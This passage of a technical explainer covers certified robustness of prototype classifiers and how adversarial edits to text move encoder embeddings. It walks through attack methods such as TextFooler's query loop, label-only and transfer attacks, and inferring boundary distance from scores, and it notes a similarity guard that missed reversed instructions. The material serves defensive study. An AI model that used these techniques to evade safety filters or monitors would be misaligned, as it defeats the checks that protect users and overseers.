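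Exact answers are also possible for other kinds of attack on a Euclidean classifier. For a pair of prototypes, the only change to the formula is that a different distance between them replaces D. If the attacker can change every coordinate by up to some limit, this is the ℓ1 distance. For the borderline refund message, the result is 0.024/(2 × 1.2) = 0.01, and changing both coordinates by 0.01 puts the embedding on the boundary, at (0.51, 0.51).

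### Certified results on images

The main published results are on images. The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and whose label provably cannot change within a given radius.

Robustness on MNIST is commonly measured at a radius of 1.58 in Euclidean distance, which is about the same as changing each of the 784 pixels by 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1. Saralajew and colleagues trained prototypes with GLVQ and classified 95.8% of the test images correctly. Using the hypothesis margin, they certified 34.4% at that radius. A variant that represents each class with whole planes of prototypes raised this to 44.7%. One certified neural network did about as well but needed at least 749 passes per image, while the margin takes one pass and one extra arithmetic operation. Saralajew and colleagues also report that their classifier could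 certify the entire CIFAR-10 test set in the 15 seconds that another method took for one image.

The certified figure of 34.4% was low mostly because the margin-based certificate missed almost half of the robust images. An attack that Saralajew and colleagues ran on the same classifier left 67.6% of the images correctly labelled. Two years later, Voráček and Hein calculated the exact distances and found that 67.1% were robust, so the attack had succeeded on nearly every image whose label could be changed.

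Voráček and Hein then trained their own prototypes to make distances to the boundary large. For these, the hypothesis margin averaged 0.39 over the test set, the two-prototype bound 1.86 and the exact distance 1.99. Restricting pixels to values between 0 and 1 raised the two-prototype bound to 1.96. The hypothesis margin was much closer to the best bound for classifiers based on ℓ∞ distance, averaging 0.355 compared with 0.362 for the bound.

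The table gives their MNIST results as percentages. The figures for the three prototype classifiers come from exact distances.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Certified at 1.58 | Certified at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voráček and Hein's prototypes | 97.3 | 73.0 | 56.1 |
| Prototypes of Saralajew and colleagues | 95.8 | 67.1 | 53.5 |
| Every training image as a prototype | 96.9 | 47.3 | 23.7 |
| Best neural network with a deterministic proof | 97.0 | 62.8 | not reported |

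Using every training image as a prototype gives nearly the same accuracy as learning the prototypes but much less robustness, presumably because unusual images then become prototypes close to other classes. The strongest competitor was randomized smoothing, which labels many noisy copies of an image and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. At a radius of 1.5, one smoothed network certified 81.8% of images, compared with 75.5% for Voráček and Hein's prototypes, but it certified none at a radius of 2.

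Prototypes in pixel space did poorly on CIFAR-10. Voráček and Hein's classifier had 49.2% accuracy and 41.9% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), compared with 77.4% and 60.7% for a certified neural network. Pixel distance is a poor guide to what a photograph shows, as the number of changed letters is to what a sentence means.

They therefore tried prototypes in an embedding space, the test closest to a text classifier. A fixed image network turned each photograph into a vector, and the classifier compared vectors by Euclidean distance, which matches human judgments of similarity better than pixel distance does. Accuracy rose to 80.3%. Within the radius they tested in this space, 40.5% of the images were provably robust, and the classifier still labelled 70.3% correctly under attack. A neural network that other researchers had trained to resist such attacks labelled only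 9.8% correctly.

The certificate held in the embedding space but gave little protection against changes to the pixels. When an attacker could change each pixel by at most 2/255, accuracy fell to 23%, and at 8/255 it fell to zero. Such changes are too small for a person to notice, but they moved the embeddings far. A text classifier with a large certified radius could fail in the same way if a misspelling moves its embeddings far enough.

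Khan and colleagues later took up this problem, again with images. They prove that if the encoder stretches distances near the input by a factor of at most L, an embedding radius of ε gives an input radius of ε/L. They train encoders to keep L small and test them on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of larger photographs. Because they check the stretching only on random samples, they call the resulting robustness empirical rather than certified.

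### Cosine thresholds

The distance to the boundary is even easier to calculate for a filter with a single prototype and a cosine threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.75 and a text has a cosine similarity of 0.78 to the prototype. These correspond to angles of 41.4 and 38.7 degrees, so the text is about 2.7 degrees from the boundary. Because angles satisfy the triangle inequality, turning the embedding by less than this amount in any direction cannot take it below the threshold. Turning it by this amount directly away from the prototype brings it to the threshold, so the difference between the two angles is the exact distance to the boundary.

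For embeddings of length one, an angle of 2.7 degrees is a straight-line distance of 2 sin(1.335°), or 0.047. This is more than the 0.03 difference between the two similarity scores, which is the distance to the flat plane that cuts the accepted cap off the sphere. The nearest point of that plane lies inside the sphere, where the encoder never places an embedding, so counting only points on the sphere gives the larger distance. Voráček and Hein used the same kind of restriction with their image embeddings, which also have fixed lengths, and it greatly increased the share of images they could certify.

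The same difference in cosine similarity gives different amounts of slack at different thresholds. A text at 0.98 with a threshold of 0.95 has 6.7 degrees of slack, but the same margin of 0.03 gives less slack at a lower positive threshold. A developer who compares the robustness of two filters should therefore convert the scores into angles first. The conversion matters most for crowded encoders, where nearly all similarities are high and a difference of a few hundredths can be a large angle.

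If a filter has several prototypes and accepts any text close enough to at least one of them, an edit must move an accepted text out of every cap it lies in, so the text's slack is at least the largest of its slacks for those caps. A rejected text only has to enter one cap, so its slack is the smallest angle to any cap. When the prototypes represent harmful requests, adding more of them makes it harder to disguise a harmful text but easier to flag a harmless one by accident.

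When a classifier instead picks the prototype with the higher cosine similarity, the slack also depends on how far apart the prototypes are. Suppose an embedding has cosine similarities of 0.78 and 0.75 to two prototypes, whose cosine similarity to each other is 0.9. The slack is at least half the difference between the embedding's angles to the prototypes, or 1.3 degrees. The sine of the exact slack is the difference in cosines divided by the distance between the prototypes after both are scaled to length one. Here that is 0.03/0.447 = 0.067, so the exact slack is 3.8 degrees.

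### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance satisfies the triangle inequality if one takes the square root of the formula given earlier, so the hypothesis margin works with it too. But the resulting radius is in Mahalanobis units, and a step of one unit can be long in some directions and very short in others. To get a guarantee in ordinary Euclidean distance, one has to allow for the worst direction, the one in which the embeddings vary least. A Mahalanobis radius r therefore guarantees a Euclidean radius of only

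$$r\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}},$$

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, the variance in that direction.

The help desk message at (0.60, 0.55) had squared Mahalanobis distances of 13.25 to billing and 10.25 to delivery. The distances are therefore 3.64 and 3.20, and the margin is half their difference, or 0.22 Mahalanobis units. The smallest eigenvalue is 0.01, the variance of the second number. Multiplying the margin by the square root of this eigenvalue, 0.1, gives a guaranteed Euclidean radius of 0.022.

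The true distance to the boundary in this example is 0.024, only slightly more, because the boundary happens to be almost exactly perpendicular to the direction of least variance. If the two classes share a covariance matrix Σ, one can calculate the true distance directly by replacing D in the earlier formula with the length of Σ⁻¹(p − q), where p and q are the two class means.

When each class has its own covariance matrix, the boundary is curved and this shortcut no longer works. *Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension* (2026), a paper on routing for data agents, proves a guaranteed radius for this case. The radius is the difference between the distances to the two prototypes, divided by the sum of two factors, one for each class. Each factor is the most that the distance to that class's prototype can change in a Euclidean step of length one. When the matrices are equal, this radius is the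 same as the one given by the formula above.

Converting a Mahalanobis radius to a Euclidean one can shrink it greatly in the large spaces of text encoders. If the embeddings hardly vary in some direction and the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance is 0.0001, a radius of 0.22 Mahalanobis units guarantees only 0.0022 in Euclidean distance. Regularizing the covariance estimate usually raises the smallest eigenvalues, so the same radius guarantees a larger Euclidean distance, but it also moves the boundary. Saralajew and colleagues caution that robustness under a learned distance of this type may not carry over to ordinary distances, and give this as a reason why one such classifier had seemed fragile in earlier tests. Higher accuracy with Mahalanobis distance, as in the safety filter of Chrabąszcz and colleagues, is therefore not evidence that small shifts are less likely to change a label.

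### Prototypes estimated from few examples

All these distances assume that the prototypes stay fixed. When a new example moves a class mean, the hypothesis margin applies in its original sense, and a text keeps its label if every prototype moves by less than the text's margin. Adding the refund message to the help desk's examples moved the billing mean by 0.103. The clear billing message has a margin of 0.208, so its label could not change and did not need to be recalculated. The borderline refund message has a margin of only 0.014, so its label could have changed. It stayed in the billing class because the billing mean moved toward it.

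A mean of a few examples is also only an estimate of the mean that the developer would get from unlimited data. *Statistical Inference for Persistence Diagrams via Landmark Embeddings* (2026), which is about summaries of geometric shape rather than text, gives a certificate that allows for this. Suppose the true means lie within distances s and t of the estimated ones. The errors can then reduce the difference b − a by at most s + t. By the triangle inequality, the label that the true means would give cannot change while the embedding moves by less than

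$$\frac{b-a-s-t}{2}.$$

For text classifiers with few examples, subtracting the errors in both means from b − a often leaves nothing. In a class whose unit-length embeddings have a mean of length 0.9, the average of five examples typically misses the true mean by about 0.19. Even with a thousand examples, the typical error is 0.014. For a text 0.02 from the boundary between two means 0.04 apart, b − a is about 0.002, far less than two such errors. The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that both errors point directly along the lines to the text, which is unlikely in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

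## How an edit to the text moves its embedding

A developer needs to know how far an edit moves an embedding and in which direction, as well as how far the embedding is from the boundary. An encoder works with tokens, the words and word fragments for which it has stored vectors. A typo therefore moves the embedding by changing which tokens the encoder receives from the tokenizer, the program that cuts a text into tokens.

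### From changed letters to a new embedding

Many tokenizers keep a common word like "refund" as a single token but have no token for the misspelling "refnud", so they split it into fragments, perhaps "ref", "nu" and "d". In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found that across five families of tokenizers, replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a whole word changed only 1.0 to 1.7. *TokSuite* (2025) adds that tokenizers that keep whole words together tend to be more vulnerable to misspellings, because those that use smaller pieces split a misspelled word much as they split the original.

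The encoder then looks up a vector for each token and passes the vectors through its layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates every token's vector using the others, so the misspelled "refund" also alters the vectors for "delivery" and "fee". The encoder then combines the token vectors into one embedding, often by averaging them. If only one vector in a twelve-token message changed, the average would move by a twelfth of that change. In a 200-token message, it would move by a two-hundredth. These fractions aren't exact because attention changes the other vectors too, but a small edit still tends to move the embedding less in a long text.

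To test whether the tokenizer matters, Tao and colleagues trained four encoders the same way. One of them reads single characters, so it has no words to break up. When they replaced 10% of the characters at random, the character-level encoder kept 70% of its score on a sentence-similarity test, while the other three kept 49% to 55%. Deleting words lowered the scores of all four about equally.

Tao and colleagues found that word edits moved the embedding about three times as far as character edits that changed the same number of tokens, so the number of changed tokens doesn't determine the distance. A plausible reason is that the fragments of a misspelled word still carry some of its meaning, whereas deleting the word removes all of its tokens.

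### How far common edits move an embedding

Most researchers report the cosine similarity between the original and edited texts. For embeddings of length one, the identity given earlier turns it into a distance,

$$\|\delta\| = \sqrt{2(1-\cos)},$$

where δ is the displacement, the vector from the old embedding to the new one. A cosine of 0.955 sounds like almost no change, but it is a distance of 0.30.

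Four sets of measurements give an idea of how far an edit moves an embedding. Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, masked one word at a time in reviews and news texts, including texts that an attack had already altered. Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *CDAE*, replaced content words in short sentences with synonyms. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares versions of one long sentence about research grants, in which "may be" becomes "may very well be". Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a guard meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning has changed. The distances in the table are calculated from the formula.

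| Edit | Encoder | Cosine | Distance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word masked, ordinary text | RoBERTa and DeBERTa | 0.986 | 0.17 | Tuck and Verma |
| One word masked, attacked text | RoBERTa and DeBERTa | 0.972 | 0.24 | Tuck and Verma |
| A tenth of content words replaced by synonyms | BERT with an added denoising network | 0.970 | 0.24 | Heydari and colleagues |
| Two harmless words added | SONAR | 0.96 | 0.28 | *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* |
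| One sentence of the same pair negated | SONAR | 0.98 | 0.20 | *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* |
| Faithful rewrites of an instruction | Nomic | 0.869 to 0.993 | 0.12 to 0.51 | Frias |
| Edits that break an instruction's meaning | Nomic | 0.832 to 0.9997 | 0.02 to 0.58 | Frias |

Edits that keep the meaning and edits that reverse it move embeddings by similar amounts. One edit in Frias's collection changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for patients with chest pain. The cosine similarity between the two versions was 0.9608, a distance of 0.28, which is about the same as for adding "very well" to the sentence about grants. The guard raised an alarm only when the cosine similarity fell below 0.60, so it missed all 56 edits that changed the meaning.

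Encoders can respond to negation, but differences in word overlap can hide the effect. Frias at first found that reversing an instruction moved the embedding less than rewriting it faithfully in all 180 comparisons, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. This was largely because the reversals kept most of the original words and the rewrites kept almost none. When Frias compared reversals and rewrites with equal word overlap, the reversals moved the embedding further in 29 of 36 comparisons. The collection has only ten pairs of each type, and one person labelled it, so the exact factors may not hold elsewhere.

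Some encoders represent negation weakly. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) examined the text encoders of two models that match sounds with descriptions. A negated description was embedded at least as close to its affirmative version as to a paraphrase of itself. In one model, negating a description had only 12% of the effect of naming a different sound.

Tao and colleagues tested how typos affect nine sentence encoders, all released before 2025, but published test scores instead of distances. The encoders kept 87% to 89% of their sentence-similarity scores after random deletion of 10% of the words, but only 51% to 63% after random replacement of 10% of the characters. The character test overstates the effect of ordinary typos, because replacing 10% of characters damages about 41% of five-letter words, far more than a single typo in a customer's message would.

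The encoders reacted almost identically to missing words but very differently to typos, largely because their tokenizers differ. A developer who changes encoders can therefore expect similar robustness to missing words but has to test typos again.

### When a displacement changes the label

With two prototypes and Euclidean distance, only part of the displacement matters. Let p be the right prototype, q the wrong one, D the distance between them and m the exact distance from the embedding to the boundary. Only movement parallel to the line from p to q changes the distance to the boundary, so the label changes when

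$$\delta\cdot\frac{q-p}{D} > m.$$

The left-hand side is the projection of the displacement onto the line between the prototypes. At the help desk, the typos moved the refund message by 0.041, with a projection of 0.035. The message was only 0.014 from the boundary, so its label changed. An edit that moved the message from (0.52, 0.50) to (0.55, 0.53) would move it slightly farther, by 0.042, but the projection would be zero and the label would stay the same.

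With more classes and one prototype each, the same test applies to every wrong prototype, and the label changes if any projection exceeds its distance. If the right class has several prototypes, a projection must still exceed its distance for the label to change, but that may not be enough, because the embedding may end up closest to another prototype of the right class.

### Chance edits and searched edits

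A random displacement typically has a much smaller component along any given line in 768 dimensions, a common size for text embeddings, than in two. For a random unit vector in 768 dimensions, the typical component is 1/√768, or about 0.036. A random displacement of length 0.30 therefore typically moves the embedding only about 0.011 along the line between the prototypes, and half the time it moves away from the boundary. If the embedding starts 0.05 from the boundary, such a displacement has about a two-in-a-million chance of moving it across.

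But the embedding has to move only 0.05 in the right direction to cross the boundary, and 0.05 is one sixth of 0.30. An edit therefore changes the label if slightly more than a sixth of its movement is in that direction along the line, even though the movement as a whole is at an angle of about 80 degrees to the line.

*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that, for classifiers with flat boundaries in d dimensions, random noise has to be about √d times as large as the smallest label-changing displacement to change the label. An embedding 0.05 from the boundary would have to move about 1.39. Two embeddings of length one that far apart have a cosine of 0.04, so the edited text would have almost nothing in common with the original. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives a worked example in 2,500 dimensions where a linear classifier is at least 15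 times more robust to random noise than to noise chosen to change the label. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) reports the same contrast on several standard datasets and models. A classifier that passes a test with thousands of random typos may therefore still be easy to attack.

An attacker can move the embedding further toward the boundary by choosing and combining small edits than by trying many random displacements. The best of 1,000 random displacements of length 0.30 would typically move it 0.035 toward the boundary, which is not enough to change the label. Suppose instead that replacing one word moves the embedding by 0.10 in a random direction and that each word has 50 possible replacements. The best of the 50 moves it about 0.008 toward the boundary. If the attacker does this for seven words and the effects add up, the embedding moves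 0.057 toward the boundary and the label changes. The attacker has then tried 350 replacements, and the whole displacement is about 0.27 long. Seven replacements chosen at random would typically move the embedding less than 0.01 toward or away from the boundary.

Attention mixes the effects of real edits, so they do not simply add up, and this calculation shows only why combining edits is so powerful. *Robustness of classifiers* shows more exactly that when an attacker can move freely within m random directions, the required displacement falls from √d to about √(d/m) times the distance to the boundary. With 30 directions in 768 dimensions and a boundary 0.05 away, a movement of about 0.25 is enough.

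### Real edits have preferred directions

The figure of two in a million assumes that every direction is equally likely, but real edits favor some directions. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) measured what happens when "not" is added to the name of a concept, using the text encoder of a model that matches images with text. The embedding moved by 31% of its length. The average cosine between the displacements for different concepts was 0.62, whereas it would be about zero for random directions in hundreds of dimensions.

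A cosine of 0.62 means that nearly 80% of each displacement's length, or about 0.24, lies along a direction common to all the concepts. If that direction has a cosine of just 0.21 with the line between two prototypes, adding "not" moves every text about 0.05 toward the same prototype. The same edit could therefore change the labels of many texts near the boundary. A developer can measure this shift in advance for a given pair of prototypes.

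Sometimes an edit should change the label, as when a user turns a harmless instruction into a harmful one. Changing "withhold" to "administer" moved the embedding by 0.28, and a classifier with a boundary 0.05 away could detect the change if at least 18% of that movement lay along the line between its prototypes. Frias's guard used only the similarity between the two texts, so it had no such line. A prototype classifier would do better only if its examples happened to differ in the same way as the two instructions.

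Crowded embeddings also make chance edits more likely to change the predicted class. If an encoder's embeddings vary mainly in 50 of their 768 directions, edits will mostly move them in those 50, and the line between two class means will usually lie in those directions too. A random displacement of 0.30 then moves the embedding about 0.042 along that line, compared with 0.011 if the displacement were spread evenly over all 768 directions. The chance of crossing a boundary 0.05 away rises from two in a million to about one in eight.

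### From a safe distance in the embedding to a safe distance in the text

Measured displacements describe only the edits that somebody tried. A guarantee for every edit up to some size requires a limit on how far the encoder can move the embedding. Khalid and Paaßen published such a result in April 2026 in *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*, and Khan and colleagues use it in their longer paper on image classifiers. Both papers call the theorem "somewhat trivial", but it shows that a certificate covering only embeddings lacks a limit on the encoder.

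Let d(x, y) be some distance between two inputs and f the encoder. The theorem needs two conditions at the input x:

- Every point within a distance ε of the embedding f(x) gets the same label as f(x).
- For every other input y, the embeddings are at most L times as far apart as the inputs, so ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L·d(x, y). L is then a local Lipschitz constant of the encoder.

The conclusion is that every input within ε/L of x gets the same label as x. To prove it, take any y with d(x, y) ≤ ε/L. By the second condition,

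$$\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le L\cdot d(x,y) \le L\cdot\frac{\epsilon}{L} = \epsilon.$$

The embedding of y is therefore within ε of f(x), and by the first condition it has the same label.

For the first condition, ε can be the hypothesis margin or any other certified radius. The second condition is harder to meet because ordinary training puts no limit on L, so a tiny change to the input may move the embedding further than any given ε. That is why invisible pixel changes could defeat Voráček and Hein's image classifier despite its certificate.

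Calculating L exactly is NP-hard even for a network with two layers, as Khan and colleagues note. One can estimate it by making random changes to the input and measuring how far the embedding moves, but the largest stretch in a sample is only a lower bound on L. This bound can be far too low because random changes rarely point close to the direction of greatest stretch, just as random displacements rarely cross a boundary. For example, an encoder might keep distances unchanged along one of 784 input directions and shrink them to a hundredth along all the others. Random changes would then shrink to about 0.037 of their length, although L is 1. A certificate based on that figure would give a radius 27 times too large.

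Khan and colleagues trained their encoders toward an L of 0.032. On CIFAR-10, the stretch averaged 0.081 over random samples and exceeded the target for 95% of them.

### What counts as distance between texts

The theorem holds for any distance between inputs. For images, the distance is usually the difference in pixel values, but text has no equally obvious measure, and each candidate has problems.

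Counting edited characters is simple and matches how people make typos, but the count can be a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. "Now open" and "not open" are one edit apart, so a guarantee for one edited character would require them to have the same label. That guarantee would not cover two messages about the same duplicate charge that are many edits apart.

Edits also come in whole numbers, so a guaranteed radius of less than one edit covers only the original text. If the most damaging single edit moves the embedding by 0.30, L is at least 0.30 per edit. With ε = 0.05, the guaranteed radius is then at most a sixth of an edit. The theorem can guarantee the label after one edit only if ε is at least 0.30.

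For two prototypes, a developer can get a better guarantee by applying the theorem only to the embedding's position along the line between them. L is then the largest movement along that line that one edit can cause. If no edit, including one to an already edited text, moves the embedding more than 0.02 along the line, a text 0.05 from the boundary keeps its label after any two edits.

Trying every possible single edit shows the farthest that one edit can move the embedding. A message of 50 letters has 1,250 versions with one letter replaced, which is manageable, but more than 765,000 with two replaced. Guarantees for larger numbers of edits need other methods.

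Counting changed tokens more closely measures the change in the encoder's input, and Tao and colleagues use this count to compare typos with deleted words. But word edits move the embedding about three times as far as typos that change the same number of tokens, so a bound L on movement per token that is large enough for word edits is too cautious for typos.

A third option is to measure the distance between the token vectors that enter the encoder's first layer. These are continuous, like pixels, so methods developed for images apply more directly. However, almost all points in that space correspond to no text, and a single typo can replace a token with several whose vectors are far from the original. A small radius around the token vectors may therefore contain no misspellings, while with a large radius the classifier would have to be robust to a vast number of inputs that nobody can type.

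### Why shrinking the embeddings does not help

Scaling down the embeddings reduces L but leaves the guaranteed radius, ε/L, unchanged. Multiplying every embedding by 0.1, for example, reduces L to a tenth. The class means are averages of embeddings, so they shrink by the same factor, as do all the distances from which the classifier calculates ε, and ε also falls to a tenth.

This rescaling does not change the labels either. It reduces the misspelled refund message's projection from 0.035 to 0.0035 and its distance to the boundary before the edit from 0.014 to 0.0014, so the projection is still 2.5 times the distance. Khan and colleagues similarly point out that forcing L down during training also pulls the classes closer together, so lowering L does not necessarily increase the radius. An encoder becomes more robust only if edits move its embeddings less relative to the distance between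 the classes.

Raw cosines are a poor way to compare the robustness of different encoders. Heydari and colleagues replaced 90% of the content words in each sentence with synonyms, then searched for the original among 3,000 sentences. The average cosine between the original and the altered sentence was 0.79 with BERT and 0.81 with SimCSE, an encoder trained to compare sentences. Yet the search found the original about 46% of the time with BERT and 84% with SimCSE. The embeddings had moved by similar amounts, but with BERT, another sentence was more often closer to the altered sentence than the original was.

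## How attacks find label-changing edits, and how prototype classifiers withstand them

An attack on a text classifier is a program that searches for an adversarial edit. It makes small changes to a text, checks how the classifier responds and builds on the changes that help, so it can succeed where thousands of random typos fail. Researchers have mostly developed these programs on ordinary tasks, such as sorting news by topic or telling positive film reviews from negative ones.

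### The attack loop

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, an attack that researchers still use as a standard test. The attacker cannot look inside the classifier but can send it texts and read the predicted label and its confidence score. TextFooler works in four steps:

1. Delete each word in turn and measure how far the score of the correct label falls. Rank the words by the size of the fall.
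2. Take the top-ranked word and look up its closest synonyms in a table of word vectors. The version in TextAttack, an open-source toolkit, takes the 50 nearest.
3. Discard synonyms that are a different part of speech or that move the embedding of the sentence too far.
4. Try the rest. If any of them changes the label, keep the one closest in meaning and stop. Otherwise, keep the one that lowers the score most and go on to the next word.

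TextFooler first ranks the words in a sentence because, as *Is BERT Really Robust?* points out, only some of them strongly influence the label. It skips words such as "the" and "when" because replacing them would damage the grammar.

The help desk classifier illustrates the loop. Suppose it reports a probability for each class that is proportional to e raised to minus the squared distance to the class's prototype, as in the prototypical networks of Snell and colleagues. The attack starts from the clear billing message at (0.7, 0.4). The other embeddings are invented.

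| Text | Embedding | Probability of billing |
|---|---|---|
| you billed me for two orders | (0.70, 0.40) | 0.589 |
| "billed" deleted | (0.50, 0.42) | 0.524 |
| "two" deleted | (0.66, 0.40) | 0.577 |
| "orders" deleted | (0.74, 0.30) | 0.629 |
| you invoiced me for two orders | (0.62, 0.43) | 0.557 |
| you invoiced me for both orders | (0.60, 0.46) | 0.542 |
| you invoiced me for both shipments | (0.50, 0.53) | 0.491 |

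Deleting "billed" lowers the probability most, so the attack replaces that word first, then "two" and finally "orders". The third replacement changes the label to delivery, although the customer is still complaining about a bill.

The ranking was a poor guide here. "Orders" came last because deleting it made the message look more like billing, but replacing it moved the embedding furthest toward delivery. Deleting a word shows what that word contributes, which can be very different from what its synonyms would contribute.

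TextFooler saves time by never going back to an earlier choice, even if that choice was a mistake. For a text of 100 words, ranking the words takes about 100 queries and each replaced word takes up to 50 more, so replacing ten words takes up to about 600. Trying every combination of 50 replacements for ten words would take about 10¹⁷. TextFooler's faster search can miss a label-changing edit, so its success rate is a lower bound on the share of texts that have one, provided that the edits it counts keep the meaning.

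### Five standard attacks

Most attacks vary the first three steps. The table follows the descriptions in Sourati and colleagues, who used all five attacks on prototype classifiers.

| Attack | Where it edits | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | The words that most influence the prediction | Replaces words with close synonyms |
| PWWS | Words that matter to the label and have an effective synonym | Replaces words with synonyms |
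| BAE | Words that most influence the prediction | Masks part of the text and inserts or replaces words that BERT suggests |
| TextBugger | Important sentences, then important words within them | Adds spaces, deletes or swaps letters, or substitutes similar characters or words |
| DeepWordBug | Words with the highest scores on its own measures of importance | Changes characters |

PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) factors in how much the best available synonym would change the score, so it would be less likely to leave "orders" until last. *BAE* (2020) uses a language model, BERT, to suggest words that fit the gap. Its sentences tend to read well, but a word can fit the gap and still change the meaning, so the attack relies heavily on its filter to reject such words. DeepWordBug and TextBugger exploit how a tokenizer breaks up misspelled words.

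TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS are several years old, but researchers still use them to compare defences. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) uses all three because they are well established. Using the same attacks makes results comparable across papers, but a defence that withstands these three may fail against a new one.

### What the attacker can see

An attacker who has the classifier's internal weights can avoid most of the trial and error by calculating gradients, which estimate how much each possible change would affect the result. HotFlip, an early attack of this kind, uses gradients to choose which characters or words to change (*destroR*, 2025). If a nearest-prototype classifier uses a publicly available encoder, an attacker who also knew or guessed its prototypes could use gradients to search directly for edits that move the embedding along the line between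 those prototypes.

Attackers more often have only the scores. With two prototypes and probabilities like those in the table, though, the scores reveal everything about the distance to the boundary. If a and b are the distances to the right and wrong prototypes, D is the distance between the prototypes and m is the distance to the boundary, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b^2-a^2 = 2Dm,$$

where p is the probability of the right class. For the original billing message, p is 0.589, the logarithm is 0.36 and D is 0.849, so m is 0.212. An attacker doesn't need to know D, because it is the same for every edit. The change in the logarithm shows exactly how far each edit moved the embedding toward the boundary relative to the others.

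If the classifier returns only labels, the attacker learns much less. Every row of the help desk table except the last would read "billing", and TextFooler would have nothing to rank. A common solution is to start from a heavily edited text that already has the wrong label, then restore as much of the original as possible while keeping the wrong label. *PivotAttack* (2026) divides label-only methods into those that evolve a population of edited texts and those that approximate the boundary. It also describes LimeAttack, which fits a simple model around the text to estimate each word's importance.

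The main drawback of a label-only attack is the number of queries it needs. *LBA* (2026) sets a fixed limit on queries and searches within it for the most fluent and similar synonym replacements. *OASIS* (2026) also works with labels alone. Withholding scores from users therefore slows an attack and increases the number of queries it needs, but doesn't prevent it.

An attacker can also prepare edits on one classifier and use them against another. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) trains a substitute model on broad labels from a clustering algorithm, then uses it to push texts toward the most distant label. Transferred edits need few or no queries to the real classifier, but they were chosen to cross the substitute's boundary and may not cross the real one.

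Recent attacks also change more than single words. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) argues that word replacement is too limited against systems that retrieve documents before classifying a text. It rewrites whole sentences instead. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses language models together to write adversarial texts against classifiers that are also language models. *destroR*, which tests Bangla classifiers, includes paraphrasing and translation into another language and back. Other researchers keep to small edits but improve the search for them, as in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026).

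Rewriting gives the attacker many more ways to move an embedding. It also makes it harder to check that the meaning stayed the same, because there is no short list of replaced words to inspect.

### Testing prototypes on text

Sourati and colleagues tested whether prototypes make a text classifier harder to attack. They built two kinds of classifier on each of three encoders (BART, Electra and a medium-sized BERT). One had an ordinary classification layer, and the other calculated the input's distances to a set of learned prototypes and passed them to a trained layer. In both, they trained only the last layer of the encoder, because prototype training did not converge when they trained the whole encoder.

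The main tests used three datasets:

- IMDB has film reviews in two classes, positive and negative, with an average of 234 tokens.
- AG News has articles on four topics, with an average of 103 tokens.
- DBPedia has Wikipedia entries in nine categories, such as places and people, with an average of 38 tokens.

On unedited texts from these datasets, the two kinds of classifier were within one percentage point of each other in accuracy.

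Sourati and colleagues ran all five attacks directly on each classifier and aimed for 800 successful edits per attack. When TextFooler attacked BERT, replacing the ordinary layer with prototypes cut the attack success rate from 88.8% to 70.5% on AG News, from 61.3% to 41.0% on DBPedia, and from 99.9% to 79.8% on IMDB. Prototypes with the best settings did better in all 45 combinations of encoder, dataset and attack.

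The next table shows their attack success rates as percentages, averaged over the three encoders and three datasets. Lower rates are better for the defender.

| Attack | Ordinary layer | Prototypes, best settings | Prototypes, average over settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 34.8 | 19.3 | 28.4 |
| DeepWordBug | 57.8 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| TextBugger | 53.4 | 31.8 | 41.3 |
| PWWS | 67.5 | 46.8 | 55.7 |
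| TextFooler | 84.5 | 61.8 | 72.5 |

Prototypes helped most against DeepWordBug's character changes. But even with the best settings, TextFooler changed the label of more than 60% of texts. That rate would be far too high for a developer who needs a classifier to withstand a determined attacker.

Attacks succeeded most often on IMDB. Against the ordinary layers, the average success rate was 82% on IMDB, 59% on AG News and 37% on DBPedia. A likely reason is that IMDB texts are longer. A single edit moves the embedding of a long text less, but the attacker has many more words to edit.

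Successful attacks on prototype classifiers also often had to change more of the text. On IMDB, TextFooler changed an average of 5.0% of the words to defeat the ordinary BERT classifier and 15.4% for the best prototype version. Across all combinations, attacks changed a larger share of words for prototypes in 71.0% of cases with the best settings, but in only 31.0% when averaged over settings.

In one of the failures, TextFooler edited a DBPedia entry about Saint Eigrad, a sixth-century saint of North Wales. It shortened "Saint" to "St" at the start and changed "North Wales saint" to "street of North Wales". Before the edit, the two prototypes that contributed most to the prediction represented agents, a category that includes people. Afterwards, the top two represented places, and the label changed from agent to place.

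Sourati and colleagues describe this change as a misspelling, but "street" is a different word. It probably came up as a synonym because "St" can stand for "saint" or "street". The edited entry still calls Eigrad a patron saint, so a careful reader would recognize a person, but the sentence is now partly false. The prototypes help explain the error by showing that the whole text had moved to a group of places, but not whether the classifier or the edit was more at fault.

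### How much of the advantage remains

Results at the best settings favor the prototype classifiers, because Sourati and colleagues chose those settings for the highest robustness. They varied the number of prototypes, the distance measure and the weights of three training goals, which gives 270 possible combinations for each encoder. The ordinary classifier had no comparable set of options.

Choosing the best of many results makes even a useless option look good. Suppose the true attack success rate were 70% with every combination. Finding 800 successful edits would take about 1,140 attempts, and chance alone would typically shift the measured rate by about 1.4 points. The lowest of 270 independent measurements would then be about 4 points below the true rate. Random differences in training could add to this, but the gap of about 18 points for BERT under TextFooler on AG News is probably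 too large to be due to chance.

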